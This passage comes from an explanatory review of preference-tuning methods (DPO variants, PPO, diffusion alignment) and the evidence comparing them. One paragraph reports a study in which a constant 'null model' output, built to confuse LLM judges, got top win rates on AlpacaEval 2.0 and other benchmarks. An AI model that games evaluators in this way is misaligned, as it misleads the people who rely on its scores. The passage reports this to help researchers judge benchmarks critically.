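- Mallows-DPO gives less weight to prompts on which people are likely to disagree.
- Length-regularised DPO adds a charge of $\alpha$ per token to the original objective.
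- CPO removes the reference policy and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer.
- ORPO does the same but compares the odds of the two answers, using length-averaged probabilities.

The survey's formula for length-regularised DPO has a sign error. Including the length penalty in the derivation gives a margin of $\beta h+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. When the chosen answer is longer, the extra terms already account for part of the preference, so the policy needs to change less. The survey subtracts the length difference, which would strengthen the push towards long answers. With $\alpha=0.01$, the correct margin for the example is 0.2, but the survey's formula gives 0.4.

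| Method | Number entering the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| IPO | 0.3 (target 0.5) | 0.04 |
| Length-regularised DPO, $\alpha=0.01$ | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| CPO, without its SFT term | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| ORPO, without its SFT term | −0.61 | 1.04 |
| SimPO | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Winata and colleagues also present a form that covers several of these losses, $f(\beta h)$, where $f$ is a convex function (one that curves upwards or is straight). DPO uses $-\log\sigma(z)$, IPO a parabola, and SLiC-HF, in a normalised version, the hinge $\max(0,1-z)$. ODPO and length-regularised DPO shift the number that goes into $f$, and Mallows-DPO rescales it. For small margins,

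$$f(\beta h)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta h+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2h^2.$$

The middle term lowers the loss as the gap between the two answers widens, and the last term raises it. For DPO and the example pair, the three terms are 0.693, −0.150 and 0.011, which add up to the same 0.554. Relative to the middle term, IPO's last term is four times as large as DPO's. SLiC-HF's last term is zero because the hinge is straight around zero, although the survey labels this term as positive for every $f$. The last term also differs from the KL penalty, because it depends only on the two answers in each pair, while the KL penalty covers everything the policy might write.

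### Images and sound

DDPO and DPOK treat each denoising step in a diffusion model as a decision, like the choice of a token in a language model. At each step the model receives the prompt, the step number and a noisy image, and its action is to produce a slightly cleaner image. The network sets the average of that next image and the sampler adds random noise of a known size, so developers can compute the probability of every step. They can then apply REINFORCE or PPO, with a reward for the finished image. DDPO maximises only the reward, while DPOK also includes the KL penalty, and the survey reports that this produced better images.

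Pixel values are continuous, unlike text, so DRaFT and AlignProp can pass the reward's gradient directly back through the denoising steps to the network's weights. This requires a differentiable reward model and a lot of memory. AlignProp saves memory by going back through only a random number of steps.

DPO is harder to transfer to diffusion models because it needs the probability of each finished answer. For a language model, this is the product of the token probabilities. But a diffusion model could reach the same picture through countless sequences of noisy images, and nobody can add up all their probabilities. A preference dataset contains only the finished pictures, not the noisy images that led to them.

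Diffusion-DPO therefore adds noise to the two finished pictures and uses the results to approximate the steps the model would have taken. At a random step, it measures how much better the policy removes the noise than the reference policy does. The loss falls when this improvement is greater for the chosen picture than for the rejected one. The method relies on all of DPO's assumptions and on the noised pictures resembling the model's real steps.

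For speech, DLPO's penalty is the diffusion model's original training loss, so the method maximises roughly

$$\alpha\, r(x_0,c)-\beta\,\|\tilde\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2,$$

where $x_0$ is the finished recording, $c$ is the text to speak, and the last term measures how badly the model predicts the noise. A KL penalty would keep the model near a frozen copy of itself, while this one keeps it good at its original task. The survey prints a minus sign before both terms. Minimising that expression would reward large errors, and maximising it would reward bad speech. The gradient printed beneath it has the two terms opposed, as they should be.

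### What a derivation leaves open

This algebra doesn't show which loss trains the better model, and neither do the loss values in the table. Those values are on different scales, so IPO's 0.04 doesn't make it better than DPO, at 0.554. PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but PPO trains online and DPO trains offline.

The DPO loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was before training. In the example, the margin would still be 0.3, and the loss the same, if the log-probability of the chosen answer had dropped from −42 to −43 and that of the rejected one from −44 to −48. Viano and colleagues trace this kind of ambiguity to the data, because a preference pair does not record whether both answers were good, both were bad, or only one was. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the loss doesn't measure whether those are better. To find out,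 researchers have to train the models and compare what they write.

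## What experiments say about which methods work better

Winata and colleagues ran no experiments for the survey. They write that the comparative performance of preference-tuning methods "remains unclear" and give two reasons. Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to its settings, and trying many settings takes a lot of computation, so researchers who propose a new method may compare it with poorly tuned older ones. Many comparisons also rely on an LLM judge, which may favour answers that are long, appear in a certain position, or come from its own model family.

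### How much tuning matters

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example of the first problem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They used PPO to train CodeLlama-34B, a programming model, on problems that come with test cases. The model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts before PPO, but only 18.0% after PPO with a small batch size.

They then put the advantages on a common scale, which brought the figure back to 38.1%. A larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy raised it to 44.4%. The first version alone would have suggested that PPO makes models worse at programming. The same three changes made almost no difference on a dialogue task, so a set-up that works for chat can fail badly on other tasks.

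### What an LLM judge measures

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge compares the tested model's answer with a fixed reference model's answer. The tested model's win rate is roughly the share of comparisons it wins.

The survey's first example of a misleading judge comes from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different instruction datasets and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Win rates ranged from 3.2% to 70.5%. Their correlation with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers was 0.96, a nearly perfect linear relationship.

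The survey cites this experiment as evidence of length bias, but the experiment can't separate length from quality. The researchers did not lengthen answers while keeping their quality fixed, and datasets with long, varied answers may have produced better models. The researchers doubted that GPT-4 was only counting tokens. The experiment also compared models trained to imitate different examples, not models with different preference tuning.

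The same paper also gives some more direct evidence against relying on the judge alone. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model a higher win rate than it gave a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%), but human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. Win rate and acceptability are different measures, since an answer can be acceptable without being impressive, but a developer would want to know both.

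AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the LLM judge's bias toward long answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question, with the text designed to confuse the judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. The length adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% because the text was short. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with LLM judges.

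This was a deliberate attack. Simpler texts containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons, and ordinary preference tuning is unlikely to produce anything like the text that succeeded. The null model's success is a strong reason to distrust a leaderboard that people have an incentive to cheat on, but much weaker evidence against an honest comparison of two training methods, where length bias is the more likely problem.

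### PPO against DPO

In an April 2024 paper, Xu and colleagues attributed the success of ChatGPT and Claude to PPO, but were puzzled that DPO often produced the best results on academic benchmarks.

They first prove that any policy PPO can find by fully optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be found by PPO. Suppose there are three possible answers. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the only preference pair marks the first answer as better than the second. A policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives the second answer zero probability and the first a probability above zero. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore minimises the loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. PPO's KL penalty rules this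 policy out because the reference policy never produces that answer.

The example is a little unfair to DPO because DPO's derivation assumes that the reference policy gives some probability to every answer that matters. But the problem also appeared in a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, where DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer wasn't in the data.

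Their experiments with language models show how much DPO depends on its data. They started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that gave safe answers 41.6% of the time, and trained it on a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and safety. PPO raised the safety rate to 99.5%, and DPO raised it to only 55.4%. The researchers suspected that the preference data was too unlike the text on which the starting model had trained, so they tried several repairs:

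| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was far less helpful. The difference was smaller on ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%; the rest were ties. When PPO was compared with iterative DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 36% of cases and iterative DPO's in 28%.

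The survey also reports the paper's finding that DPO fails on hard tasks such as programming. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. PPO raised this to 22.4%, iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%, and ordinary DPO lowered it to zero, with the model writing meaningless code fragments.

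This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because PPO learned from programs the model had just written, while ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The feedback came from test cases, not people, so the results aren't evidence about learning human preferences. PPO didn't always help. The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved slightly fewer introductory problems after PPO than before (29.4% against 30.0%).

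### Why online training did better

A month later, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). To separate the effect of the data source from that of the loss, they used the IPO loss for both online and offline training.

The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters to relabel four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. For online training, the researchers used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then judged the policy's new answers. Both policies had 770 million parameters in the main experiments. The researchers compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, because a policy that drifts further has more chances both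 to improve and to exploit mistakes in the model that judges it.

Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though both methods began with the same preference labels. Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap.

The first explanation was that online training does better because it sees a wider range of answers. To test this, researchers saved everything the online policy wrote during training, shuffled it, and trained an offline policy on it. This barely helped on most datasets, although the offline policy saw the same answers. Training on the same data in its original order would have reproduced the online run, and the results got worse only when the data was heavily shuffled.

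Another possibility was that the fixed datasets contained poor answers. To test this, the researchers replaced them with pairs written by the fully trained online policy, which had a very high win rate. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point.

Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. The offline policies were better than the online policies at telling which answer in a pair was preferred, which is what the loss trained them to do, but they wrote worse answers. The probability of the chosen answers fell during training, most sharply in the offline runs. This is a practical effect of the ambiguity in the DPO loss.

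Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy, so that the model was learning about answers it was likely to give.

The survey summarizes Tang and colleagues' paper as showing that a "more careful approach to the data generation process" can mitigate the weaknesses of offline learning. This is close to their own conclusion, but the survey leaves out the experiments that explain it. The data has to be close to what the model currently writes, and it has to be updated as the model changes. Neither better answers nor more varied ones were enough, though a reader would probably take "careful" to mean one or the other. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline algorithm with constantly refreshed data is effectively an online one, so the remedy amounts to making offline training more online.

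Both studies used models that are now outdated. Tang and colleagues used small models and an artificial judge, and they did not equalise the amount of computation, which is higher for online training. Their explanation has held up better than either paper's rankings of methods.

### What RainbowPO's test compared

The survey says that, among offline methods, RainbowPO "can yield the best performance" when tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. All seven of the survey's authors developed RainbowPO, but the survey does not mention this when describing the method.

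In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) sorted the differences between DPO variants into seven components and combined the three that seemed most useful: SimPO's division by answer length, the prompt weighting from Mallows-DPO, and a blend of DPO's reference policy with SimPO's fixed margin. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a preference pair. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where its verdicts agree with people's about 68.5% of the time.

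After one pass through the data, RainbowPO's length-controlled win rate was 48.08% and SimPO's was 47.96%. This gap is well within the margin of error of nearly a point, and a second judge put SimPO slightly ahead. After three passes, RainbowPO reached 51.66%, SimPO 48.40% and DPO 43.65%. The survey's claim is therefore true for this one model and benchmark, and only against offline methods, because the test did not include PPO or online DPO.

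The set-up also favoured RainbowPO, because the researchers used AlpacaEval 2.0 both to choose its components and to report its final score. They did, however, retune DPO and SimPO for the longer runs. This made a large difference to DPO, which had scored only 37.95% after one pass. SimPO's lead over DPO fell from ten points to less than five, which supports the survey's criticism of weak baselines.

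Zhao and colleagues' results for individual components are more useful than their headline score. They added six components to DPO one at a time, most of them from papers that claimed to improve on DPO. Only division by length clearly helped, raising the average over two judges and two kinds of win rate by 1.8 points. Three others changed the average by less than 0.2 points, while IPO's squared loss lowered it by 1.2 and a fixed margin lowered it by 0.7.

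### The search for a common benchmark

The survey calls for a benchmark to compare preference-tuning methods systematically. Liu and colleagues, who criticised the survey's classification, also published one of the broader comparisons of DPO variants. They applied nine offline methods to four starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then averaged the results of six tests of instruction following, mathematics, science, reasoning and general knowledge. These tests score accuracy, so a judge's bias toward long answers doesn't affect the results.

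The table below lists their averages alongside the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates that Zhao and colleagues measured after one pass through the data. Before this training, the "Base" models had only been trained to imitate example answers, while the "Instruct" models were their developers' finished chat versions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, LLaMA-3 Instruct | Six tests, LLaMA-3 Instruct | Six tests, LLaMA-3 Base | Six tests, Mistral Instruct | Six tests, Mistral Base |
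|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 38.6 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 38.0 | 38.2 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 34.8 | 38.2 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 26.5 |
| KTO | 35.6 | 37.3 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 28.6 |
| CPO | 31.9 | 38.6 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| ORPO | 22.9 | 37.3 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| SimPO | 48.0 | 37.8 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| SLiC-HF | – | 37.4 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 27.5 |
| Length-regularised DPO | – | 38.5 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 26.0 |
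| RRHF | – | 38.7 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 25.2 |

The methods rank very differently on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the six tests. With LLaMA-3 Instruct, SimPO beats DPO by ten points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but is slightly behind it on the six tests. ORPO gains nothing on AlpacaEval 2.0, yet it is the best method for Mistral Base on the six tests. Most of that lead comes from one instruction-following test, where ORPO scored 28.4 and the next best method scored 12.9.

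In Liu and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3, SLiC-HF, KTO and SimPO all have higher averages than ORPO, although they write that ORPO has the highest average on both base models.

Preference tuning barely helped the finished chat models on these tests. All nine methods made Mistral Instruct worse, and the best result for LLaMA-3 Instruct was a gain of 0.1. These results don't show that the training failed, because the tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, and training on comparisons between chat answers may improve neither much. AlpacaEval 2.0 comes closer to measuring what people prefer, but its scores reflect the judge's biases. In both studies, AI models rather than people labeled the preference pairs. Neither study is therefore the benchmark that the survey calls for, and neither supports choosing a DPO variant from its published ranking alone.

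Experiments more clearly favor online training over offline training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared the two on tasks with and without checkable answers. Fully online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both were significantly better than offline DPO. "Semi-online" DPO, which only periodically updates the copy of the model that writes the answers, performed nearly as well as the fully online methods.

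This fits the finding by Tang and colleagues that a little shuffling does no harm. The answers need to be recent, but they don't have to come from the latest version of the model. This is useful in practice because semi-online training can continue while a long task finishes. The result also suggests that the comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning was partly misconceived, since much of DPO's disadvantage came from using it offline.

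### Checkable answers and human preferences

Large developers have not settled on one method. Xu and colleagues mention chatbots trained with PPO, while Zhao and colleagues name Meta's Llama and Mistral's models as successes for DPO. Liu and colleagues report that Meta added a term to the DPO loss to keep the probability of chosen answers from falling, a problem that Tang and colleagues observed.

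The larger change since then is in where the reward comes from. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model describes reinforcement learning with two sources of reward. Rules and test cases check answers to suitable mathematics and programming problems, while a reward model scores responses to tasks with no definite answer, such as creative writing. For R1, released a month later, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers and added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in a later stage.

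Human preferences have become less important where a program can check answers, but they still matter for tone, helpfulness and other qualities that no program can verify. Checking by program also avoids some of the problems with LLM judges, because an answer with a wrong sum fails however long or persuasive it is.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that training a model on only one of the two kinds of task brought limited gains on the other, and sometimes made the model worse at it. Fine-tuning the trained model on the other kind led to significant improvements.
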